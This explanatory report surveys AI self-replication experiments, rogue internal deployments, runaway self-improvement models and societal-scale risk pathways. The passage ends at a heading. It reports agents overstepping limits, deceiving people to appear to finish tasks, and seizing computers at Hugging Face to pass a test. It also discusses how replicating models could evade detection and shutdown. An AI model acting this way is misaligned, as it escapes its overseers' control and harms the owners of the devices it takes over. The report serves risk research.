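On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published newer results on whether a small model could spread across poorly secured household devices without using a data centre. The tests involved open-weight models, which anyone can download, so obtaining the model files was no obstacle.

Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* describes three experiments. In the first, researchers ran one model across 15 connected television boxes costing about $55 each. In the second, a model with 9 billion weights got itself running on eight of nine kinds of hardware without human help. In the third, an agent started on one of eight simulated devices, which the researchers had left without password protection, and tried to spread to the rest. One model, GLM-5.2, reached all eight in four of five trials.

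In the third experiment, GLM-5.2 could manage the whole process, but it installed a much smaller model on each device rather than a copy of itself. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights and ran on a separate server throughout, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* points out. It was too big for the devices, which could only fit smaller models. Gupta reports in *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* that models with under 30 billion weights could do many of the steps but struggled to complete the sequence.

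Anthropic estimated that small models could reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026. It expects any resulting outbreak to spread slowly, with infections taking days to double. If they doubled every three days, one infected device would become a million in about two months (20 doublings), assuming nobody intervened and vulnerable devices did not run out. One test also showed self-improvement through memory, with no change to the weights. Copies inherited notes from earlier attempts, and their success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

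Uuk and colleagues are more cautious about the evidence overall. They assessed 19 studies of abilities and tendencies relevant to loss of control and rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", their lowest grade. The two studies of replication had conflicting results. The grade describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely replication is. The review covers models only up to mid-2025, before the Palisade and Anthropic results. Better evidence may be hard to get, because a fully realistic test would mean releasing a replicating system onto the internet.

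### The cost of staying online

A system that rented its compute would have to earn enough to pay for it. Take a model the size of GLM-5.2. At one byte per weight, its files occupy 744 gigabytes. Eight data-centre chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each could hold them, with room for the model's working memory. Rents vary by provider and contract, but $2 to $5 per chip per hour is a reasonable range for a rough budget:

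monthly cost = 8 chips × hourly rent × 720 hours

| Rent per chip per hour | Cost per month | Earnings needed per day |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $11,520 | $384 |
| $3 | $17,280 | $576 |
| $5 | $28,800 | $960 |

At $3 per chip per hour, an AI would have to earn $576 a day to keep the eight chips running. A skilled freelance programmer can earn that much, but 80,000 Hours reports that Claude Opus 4.7 earned nothing in any of four runs when it had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as possible. The $5,000 would pay for less than nine days of running the chips.

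Covering the rent would keep one copy running, but the system would need a surplus to expand. If each copy earned 10% more than it cost each month and spent the surplus on new copies, their number would double in about seven months. The number would halve in about the same time if each copy earned 10% less than it cost. Copies competing for the same jobs would also drive down their own earnings. But one set of chips can serve many agents at once, so the cost per agent could be much lower.

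An AI system that stole computing power would not have to pay for it. Live Science reports that in December 2025, researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba described an experimental agent that had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Criminals already control large numbers of hijacked household devices. One network, Kimwolf, infected more than 2 million, most of them cheap television boxes.

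### Hardware, detection and shutdown

Hijacked devices are free but very slow. Anthropic's 15 television boxes together produced 0.39 tokens per second, or about 34,000 a day. At that speed, a million tokens would take a month. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident produced several million each. A system could use better computers, but people tend to watch those more closely.

Copying large files also attracts attention. O'Reilly told *The Guardian* that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for each new copy would be very noticeable. Small models are easier to miss. A model with 9 billion weights at one byte each would take 12 minutes to transfer over a home connection of 100 megabits per second, compared with nearly 17 hours for GLM-5.2. Anthropic suggests that internet providers look for unusually large downloads to devices such as television boxes.

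An AI system that rented compute would need an account in someone's name, and the provider could close that account after a complaint or a missed payment.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, rejects the idea that a runaway AI would be unstoppable. "Turn the power off and it goes away," he told Scripps News. This is convincing for a data centre with one operator, but less so for a million devices in different homes, whose owners may not know that anything is wrong. Schneier also notes that many such devices can't be repaired once someone finds a flaw. He objects that Anthropic's proposals put the burden on device makers and internet providers, and wants AI companies to be liable for the harm their products do.

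### Unauthorised copies inside AI companies

It may be easier for AI systems to start expanding inside an AI company's own network, which already has the model, the compute and agents with broad permissions. In May 2026, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of "rogue deployments" at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

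METR asked whether the companies' agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start an unauthorized deployment. It concluded that they plausibly did, but only on a small scale. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. The agents were good at tasks with quick, clear feedback but weaker at strategy and stealth.

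Some of the evidence on agents' motives comes from METR's 44 documented incidents, in which agents often overstepped limits or deceived people to finish a hard task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power. An unauthorised deployment would therefore be more likely to begin with an agent seeking extra compute for a task than with one trying to escape.

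A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a hostile AI. According to 80,000 Hours, he found that an agent might be able to start a setup big enough to run about one copy of a frontier model. If that cost as much as the example above, the bill would be a few hundred dollars a day, which a large AI company could easily overlook. He estimated that Anthropic would catch a rogue model within days, or weeks at most, because it would need to take many actions to achieve anything significant. Anthropic and OpenAI also required two people to approve access to model weights.

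The July incident at OpenAI fits that estimate fairly well, since OpenAI stopped the tests 11 days after the agents started their second message board. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had launched those agents itself and its monitoring differed from Anthropic's.

METR's assessment has limits too. The companies could withdraw without the public finding out, and METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its conclusions. METR expected that within months rogue deployments would become substantially harder to shut down, and it tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

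## Could self-improvement run away within ten years?

An AI system can become more powerful without spreading to more computers, because better software can get more out of the chips it already has. Self-improvement would run away if AI systems kept finding such improvements faster and faster, with no extra people or chips. This could happen within ten years, but only if AI takes over nearly all of AI research and its ability grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement. Nobody has yet made a good measurement of which grows faster.

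### A model of the feedback loop

Most researchers who study this question adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain economic growth:

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of AI software, measured by how much work it can do on a given set of chips. R is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and k is a constant. λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress. It is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, and lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate unless research effort increases.

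Human research therefore slows down unless companies keep hiring. AI researchers are different, because when software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them. If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, R rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Progress speeds up if r = λ/β is above 1, meaning each doubling of A takes less time than the last, and slows down if r is below 1. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion assumes that r is above 1.

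The table sets β at 1 and the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (a 1,000-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 15.7 months | 7.6 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 4.5 months | 3.8 years |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 1.3 months | 2.2 years |

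If r is 1.2, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings would take only 7.7 times as long as the first, or just under three years. Taken literally, the equation makes A infinite at that point. Researchers who use it don't expect that, because r must fall below 1 as software approaches its physical limits, but they disagree about how far away those limits are.

Software could still improve greatly if r is below 1. At 0.8, it would become about 3,000 times as efficient in ten years, though most of the gain would come early.

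Progress might also start faster than the table assumes, because full automation would greatly increase research effort. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one benchmark, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that would take a person up to a day. At that rate, the chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. But the calculation assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computation than today's models, and the first such systems may need far more for each task.

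### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If software doubles three times while total effort doubles twice, r is 1.5.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected such estimates in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for software less closely related to AI ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem. Their best guess for AI software was between 1 and 4. They lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware, since past researchers had more chips every year.

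Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, measured research effort in three fields of AI by the number of papers published. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest was for language models, with a 90% range of about 1.1 to 3.2, but the ranges for image recognition and reinforcement learning extended well below 1.

Their second method used data from OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. Each year, spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold, staff about 2.3-fold and training efficiency about threefold. If compute gets two thirds of the weight, r is about 0.96. Changing the measure of effort from papers to staff and compute therefore moves the estimate across the threshold.

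Neither measure is good. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas borrowed from image recognition, and counting one company's staff leaves out academic research. Including academics would probably raise the estimate, because their numbers and compute have grown more slowly than those of AI companies. Both methods also assume that software improved at a steady rate, and the evidence for that is weak.

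Chan and colleagues averaged the three estimates based on papers and got a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With those values, progress would become ten times as fast within about 17 months of full automation. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas duplicated work should make the increase less than double. Growing compute may have produced some of the gains that the method attributes to researchers. With λ at 1 and the same r, the 17 months would become about 23. If compute did produce some of the gains, r is also too high.

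### Can better thinking replace experiments?

The main objection to a runaway is that experiments need chips, and the supply of chips already limits human researchers. If a million AI researchers shared the chips that a thousand people had used, each would get a thousandth as much compute as each person had.

How much this matters depends on whether more thought can make up for fewer experiments. Ho and Whitfill considered a middle case where it partly can. Compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending, so in this case doubling the number of AI researchers on fixed hardware would raise research output by only 26% (2^(1/3)). That divides every estimate of r by three, so even the highest falls from 1.9 to about 0.6.

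Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the middle case, σ is 1. If σ is above 1, AI researchers can replace experiments without limit, and the original condition that r must exceed 1 still applies. If σ is below 1, a shortage of experiments eventually puts a ceiling on the pace. Giving thinking and experiments equal weight, the greatest speed-up that unlimited thinking could bring is:

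maximum speed-up = 2^(σ/(1 − σ))

The pace of progress could at most double if σ is 0.5, but it could become about 30 times as fast if σ is 0.83, a case Davidson discusses in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* A bottleneck could therefore rule out a runaway in the mathematical sense and still allow decades of progress in a year or two.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by increasing their compute per employee by a larger percentage than compute's relative price fell, compute and researchers are good substitutes.

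On this test σ was 2.58, which would allow a runaway. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments as large as the companies' biggest models instead of raw compute, σ was −0.10. Their economic model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that no amount of thinking can replace a missing experiment.

The results conflict because raw compute became cheaper while full-size experiments became more expensive. If the price of a calculation falls to a tenth but the biggest models need 100 times as many calculations, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. Companies that spend a growing share of their money on compute then seem to be switching to a cheaper input if we measure the price of a calculation, but paying more for something they can't do without if we measure the price of a full-size experiment.

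The data cannot show which estimate is right, because there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of full-size experiments the same every year, so the second estimate is especially doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites another estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%.

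The answer depends heavily on whether small experiments show what will work in large models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But the transformer, the design behind current language models, gives large gains in large models and fairly small gains in small ones, so researchers who tested it only at small scale might have passed over it. Whitfill and Wu also show that extrapolating from small experiments can remove the bottleneck only if AI researchers keep getting better at it.

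The most recent evidence comes from METR's work inside Anthropic. According to extracts on the blog thezvi, METR saw no sign that compute, data or a shortage of new ideas would significantly slow progress in the next 12 months. METR was not confident of this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail. Anthropic removed the analysis from the public version. A year without a bottleneck is also compatible with a σ below 1, since the ceiling may still be far off.

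### Other limits on the pace

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) proves that AI capability cannot approach infinity at a fixed date unless the time between generations shrinks towards zero. Training a new frontier model can take three months or more, and a new generation every three months would mean only 40 generations in ten years.

Progress would still be faster than exponential with three months between generations if the first generation doubled A, the second quadrupled it and the third multiplied it by eight. Companies could also shorten training. In Forethought's example, a company could use a 30-fold gain in training efficiency to train a model with ten times as much effective compute in a third of the time. Developers can also improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch.

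Training data may run short sooner. Chan and colleagues report that from 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress. But in coding and mathematics, models can generate their own practice material and check the answers automatically. Much of AI research also allows quick checks, whereas in fields such as biology a model may have to wait for laboratory results. Runaway self-improvement might therefore produce systems that are superhuman at programming but much less capable elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

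Work that only people can do also limits how fast AI can improve itself. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a model published in October 2026, separates improvements that make AI cheaper to run from improvements that let it do new tasks. Only the second kind reduces the share of research that people must do. If people had to do a tenth of the work at their present speed, research could become at most ten times as fast, however many AI systems did the rest.

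Chips and electricity matter a great deal to the kind of progress AI has made so far, but less to a runaway in software alone, which by definition uses fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used to train leading models has grown four to five times a year since 2010, while the world's stock of AI chips now grows about 3.3 times a year. If both trends continued, the share of the world's chips used by the largest training runs would grow by about a third each year, which can't go on for a decade.

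The supply of AI chips and data centres is already showing signs of strain. The cost of renting AI chips used to fall by about 30% a year, but Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that it rose by 30% in the four months to spring 2026. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Anthropic lists electricity grid expansion as another possible constraint. If AI's growth has to be funded from AI revenue, these limits could slow it before research is fully automated.

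### What a doubled pace shows about r

METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before does not show that r is above 1. In the growth model, a large enough increase in research effort doubles the pace whether r is 0.8 or 1.2. If Anthropic then stopped adding people and chips, progress would keep accelerating with an r of 1.2 but gradually slow with an r of 0.8. Anthropic has kept adding both, so nobody has observed which would happen.

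Even with the faster pace, r could be lower. Suppose software and research effort each used to double once a year, so that r was 1, and software now doubles twice a year. If effort also doubles twice a year, r is still 1, but if effort doubles four times a year, r is only 0.5. Effort may have grown very quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months, though from an unknown and probably small base.

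Cunningham and colleagues proposed a more direct test using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They calculated that AI progress would keep speeding itself up if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

They then estimated the actual gain. Claude models had improved by 16 points since February 2025, when AI gave programmers little measurable help. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09). This is below the threshold even using the fourfold figure, which is probably too high.

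However, the gain per point may have risen recently, which the average would not show. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each was worth about 19%, which is above the threshold. If the total gain was 1.6 times, a more cautious estimate, the same eight points were worth about 6% each. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

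Companies could narrow this range by publishing how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents. They could also give research teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and compare how many useful improvements each team finds, as Ho and Whitfill suggest.

### Three pictures of the next ten years

Anthropic describes three possible futures, and each has supporters among researchers.

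In one scenario, progress stalls. Good research judgement might not emerge from more data and compute, or the supply of chips and energy might run short. Anthropic considers this unlikely because none of the abilities it measures has levelled off. Many researchers are less sure. For *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at AI companies and universities, and 16 expressed doubts at some point that improvements would build on one another. The most common reason for doubting an early runaway was that AI still needs a breakthrough in an area such as memory, creativity or taste. But 12 of the 21 who gave a clear view expected current trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers.

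Belief was stronger inside the leading companies than at universities. The people Field interviewed suggested three explanations: believers choose to work at these companies, staff have repeatedly seen progress beat their expectations, and the companies have a financial reason to exaggerate.

Another possibility is that AI does more and more of the work while people choose the goals and judge the results. Anthropic thinks this is where current trends lead. It imagines companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or more, with progress limited by whatever people still have to do. Nathan Lambert describes a milder version in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*. He expects AI to become reliable at many tasks that it now rarely manages, but not intelligent enough to transform whole fields.

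The third possibility is a runaway loop. Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that automated research might soon start one, and that governments should prepare despite the uncertainty. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) gave rough estimates of about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten.

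Forecasts of when the loop might start vary widely. In a study METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median probability of 20% that growth in effective compute, which combines chips and software, would become three times as fast by 2029. A group of forecasters with strong records gave 8%. The top of METR's current range for Anthropic is already about that fast, but that range covers only one company. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028.

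The second picture fits the evidence so far best, since people still set the direction and the pace has risen. It could turn into the third without an obvious break. On the model's figures, a loop with an r of 1.2 would need about three years after full automation, so ten years is long enough if automation arrives by the early 2030s. But r must also stay above 1 once hardware stops growing, which is a harder condition to meet. Most estimates that account for this are below 1 or span it.

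### AI 2027 and events since

The best-known account of runaway self-improvement is *AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves until, within a few years, they far exceed human ability. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, points out that this may depend on rapid progress from better algorithms.

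At first, events seemed to lag behind the scenario. In spring 2026, Todd accepted an estimate that AI had made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive. Because research also needs compute, he expected this to make progress only about 1.2 times as fast. With Kokotajlo's central assumptions, the scenario team's forecasting model predicted that a runaway would start about two years later, in 2028.

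METR's assessment changed the comparison. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, judged that a doubled pace in October 2026 was several months ahead of the scenario. Todd extended Anthropic's figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by year's end.

Being ahead at this stage supports the scenario's early steps, in which AI becomes a useful researcher and speeds up the company that built it, but it is weaker evidence for the later ones. The comparison rests on METR's rather uncertain estimate for one company, and Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up of its own. Todd's dates also assume that the remaining tasks will be no harder to automate than those AI has taken over. A runaway requires AI to do the research without people and progress to keep accelerating afterwards, and neither has happened yet.

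## Could the effects reach the scale of a whole society?

AI could harm a whole society even without runaway self-improvement. Researchers have described four main ways this might happen. An AI system could suddenly escape control, one fault could affect many users at once, small harms could add up until institutions fail, or people could slowly lose influence as institutions come to rely on AI. The shared fault has the best evidence, because ordinary software has already caused failures this way. The other three rest more on argument, and experts disagree widely about how likely they are.

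### Harm that nobody intends

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts societal-scale risks with up to five questions about the people who created the AI. The first "no" determines the type of risk.

| Question about the creators | Type of risk if the answer is no | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is one group mainly accountable? | Diffusion of responsibility | Trading programs from many firms crash a market |
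| Did they expect a major effect on society? | Bigger than expected | A research prototype escapes from a laboratory |
| Did they expect a substantial risk? | Worse than expected | A popular product causes problems and partly solves them, but only for its users |
| Did they intend harm? | Wilful indifference | A company accepts misinformation as a side effect of profit |
| Were they acting for a state? | Criminal weaponisation | Terrorists build an AI weapon |

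If every answer is yes, the risk is state weaponisation. Only the two kinds of weaponisation require ill intent. The pricing programs that raised petrol stations' margins fit the first row, and the flattering GPT-4o update fits the third. Facebook's critics would put its 2018 ranking change in the fourth, because managers kept the new ranking after staff had reported its side effects.

Critch and Russell's real-world example of diffused responsibility is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes. US regulators traced much of it to one investor's program, which sold contracts at a fixed share of recent trading volume, regardless of price. Other programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell even more. Most prices soon recovered after an automatic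 five-second pause at one exchange helped stop the fall, but labour markets and court systems have no such pause.

### A sudden loss of control

Most writing about AI catastrophes describes one abrupt event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this view the decisive hypothesis and traces it to two ideas from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. One is that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. The other is that many different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, such as avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligent system whose goal is to make paperclips kills people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful material.

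The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. This would require systems that have the necessary abilities and a tendency to use them. The danger also depends on the importance of the systems they work with and on what they can access and are permitted to do. In February, the report judged that current systems lacked the necessary abilities.

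The break-in at Hugging Face in July did not meet this definition either, because people stopped it within days. But it is evidence for Bostrom's second idea, because the agents' only goal was to pass a test, and they took over computers to do so. It is weaker evidence that agents could keep such control against determined opposition.

A sudden loss of control depends more on rapid self-improvement than the other three routes do. Chan and colleagues fear that people would have little or no oversight of automated research and might then permanently lose control of superintelligent systems.

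### One fault in many places

Copies of a model tend to share its faults, and ordinary software shows how far a shared fault can spread. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Windows. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had already crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, although nearly all were working again within two weeks.

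Fewer than 1% of the world's Windows computers crashed, so the damage depended on what those computers were used for as well as how many crashed. The same applies to AI. Suppose a fault in a chatbot with 800 million users costs 1% of them money. Those 8 million people would have to lose $12,500 each for the total to reach $100 billion. A fault in the software that runs payments or electricity could do as much damage with far fewer copies in use.

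People notice a crash at once, which limits how long it lasts. A fault that slightly distorts medical or financial advice could go unnoticed for much longer, as the higher petrol margins in Germany did.

### Small harms that add up

Kasirzadeh's alternative to the decisive hypothesis is the accumulative hypothesis. In this scenario, AI causes many smaller disruptions, such as misinformation, security breaches, lost jobs and declining trust, which together weaken the systems that society depends on. Then an event that a healthy society would have survived, perhaps one unrelated to AI, triggers an irreversible collapse.

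This could bring together people who worry about human extinction and people who worry about AI ethics, two groups who often argue. Geoffrey Hinton has said that his worries about extinction differ from the ethical concerns of the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, the harms Gebru worries about could be early stages of the catastrophe Hinton fears.

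The outcome depends on whether people repair the damage as fast as it builds up. As a made-up example, suppose a society starts with a resilience of 100 and AI takes away 4 points a year:

damage next year = damage this year × (1 − share repaired) + 4

If people repair 20% of the existing damage each year, resilience levels off at 80. If they repair only 5%, it sinks towards 20. Suppose a severe crisis would destroy any society with a resilience below 50. The society that repairs 20% would always survive, but the one that repairs 5% would become vulnerable after about 20 years. After ten years, their resilience would be 82 and 68, so both would still survive. Slow accumulation might therefore do most of its damage after the ten-year period in question, even though the choices that led to it came much earlier.

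Researchers have measured some individual harms, including the effects of flattering chatbots and of feeds that show hostile posts. But they have no agreed measure of a society's resilience, and little evidence about whether these harms make one another worse. If a society collapsed after a war or a financial crisis, it would also be hard to tell how much AI had contributed.

### Institutions that need people less

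*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could affect a whole society without a crisis or an AI system that seeks power. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well for two reasons. The first is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. The second, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true, is that they depend on human work and thought, so they would fail if they neglected people for long.

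AI could weaken both. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote, consumer spending made up about 70% of the US economy, and workers had received roughly 60% of national income for more than a century. If AI did most of the work, companies would pay people less, and people would have less money to influence what companies make. Firms that insisted on human decisions would lose business to faster competitors. People's expectations could also speed up automation, because fewer people would train for a profession they expected AI to take over.

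People might not notice at first, because they could become richer while losing influence. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people receive 60. If it grows tenfold and their share drops to 10%, they receive 100 units, which is two thirds more than before. But nine tenths of the income, and the influence that comes with it, now goes to someone or something else. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if people can no longer afford necessities, for example because AI companies have bid up the price of land and energy. With the numbers above, that would start to happen if the price of necessities rose by more than two thirds.

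Governments could tax the AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would last, because a state that lives on taxes from AI needs its citizens less and so has less reason to represent them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, and many of them are undemocratic. But Norway was a strong democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so the source of a state's money does not by itself determine whether the state is democratic.

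Critch and Russell tell a fictional story of how the process might end. Managers use AI assistants that gradually take over their jobs, and fully automated companies outcompete the rest. Companies in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another and form a "production web" that no longer needs people as workers or customers. Auditors cannot follow what it does, and by the time it starts using up farmland and drinking water, people depend on it too much to switch it off. The story shows that the idea is coherent, but not that it is likely. Critch and Russell compare the web to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find hard to shut down or even regulate.

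*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents rather than one. Much of the work to prevent it would therefore have to happen outside AI companies, in how society adopts AI and meets people's basic needs. Making each AI system obey its owner would not be enough, because the owners' choices drive the process. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

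The gradual accounts have critics too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, and finds that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI while human influence declines. This is a demanding assumption because AI companies need chips, electricity, investors and working courts, so a society whose institutions were failing might also stop producing better AI. The objection applies more to the collapse Kasirzadeh describes than to an economy that keeps growing without people.

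Early data on jobs show only faint signs of such a change. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, national studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment. Several other studies found fewer jobs for early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, but not for older workers in the same occupations. On one online platform, writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. Another study found that demand for freelance machine learning programmers rose by 24%. Kulveit and colleagues' argument concerns AI that can do nearly everything people do, so these figures neither confirm nor refute it.

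### AI as normal technology

In the best-known sceptical account, *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming independent actors in it. They mean "normal" as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it.

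Narayanan and Kapoor first argue that adoption is slow, because a new method has to become a useful product and then people and organisations have to change how they work. In slides on the same argument, Narayanan gives the example of programming, where language models came first, then code editors that use them, and then individuals who make simple apps with AI. Electricity took decades to raise productivity in factories, because owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings and working methods around it. In fields where mistakes can kill, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to trail decades behind what the technology can do. They also think exam results are a poor measure of practical value, since a lawyer's job, for example, involves much more than answering bar exam questions.

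Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. A more intelligent system doesn't automatically have more power, because people decide what it may control. Greater intelligence may also help little in some areas. They doubt AI will ever be much better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests, since these tasks are difficult partly because the world is unpredictable.

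Their answer to the paperclip example is that a company would trust an AI system with important work only after it had done well at less important work, and a system that took every instruction so literally would fail long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Companies can also guard against a system that behaves badly by limiting its permissions, monitoring it, auditing its work and installing automatic cut-offs, as they do with other dangerous machinery.

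Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that institutions adapt. Uber and Cruise gave up their self-driving car programmes after serious accidents, while the more cautious Waymo expanded. Regulators and customers can therefore punish carelessness, although less reliably when the victims aren't customers. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make society more resilient to failures instead of trying to confine powerful AI to a few companies.

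They take harms from AI such as inequality, job losses and concentrated power seriously, though their analysis leaves out military AI. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, points out that their argument gives no reason to oppose laws against present harms such as deepfakes. They disagree with Kulveit and colleagues mainly about whether institutions will keep adapting, whereas they reject most of the case for a sudden loss of control.

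### Replies and the evidence since

*AI is not normal technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor infer too much from the early pace of change, because a technology can start gradually and still turn out to be unlike anything before it. This is a fair point, but it does not show that AI will follow that path.

People in the United States have taken up AI faster than they took up personal computers or the internet. The share of American workers using it rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by mid-2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that many of the people counted in such figures use AI very little. In the survey behind the comparison with computers and the internet, AI assisted with only about 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours in 2024. Use also ranged from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture.

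Adoption has been much faster inside AI companies, as Anthropic's growing use of Claude for research shows. These companies build the technology, employ people who understand it and need no regulator's permission to use it in research. AI companies could still change rapidly if hospitals were slow to adopt AI, though the slow adoption would delay the effects on everyone else.

The July incidents count against the idea that AI has only the power people grant it, because the agents took access that nobody had given them. But OpenAI had not used all the safeguards it applies to its products, and Hugging Face's defenders eventually shut the agents out. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably take this as support for ordinary security measures. Their argument that systems must first prove themselves in minor tasks looks weaker, because the agents came from a leading developer and were reliable at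 much ordinary work, yet lacked restraint when a task was impossible.

*AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models did something that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused real harm. Unwanted behaviour therefore seems common, but existing defences, or the models' own limits, seem to usually contain it. Outsiders cannot work out the rate of incidents because they don't know how many tasks the models did in total.

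The evidence from 2026 has weakened the sceptics' case about how AI systems behave more than their case about how societies respond. The incidents show that capable agents will break rules on a large scale, but no case so far shows institutions failing to recover.

### Where experts agree

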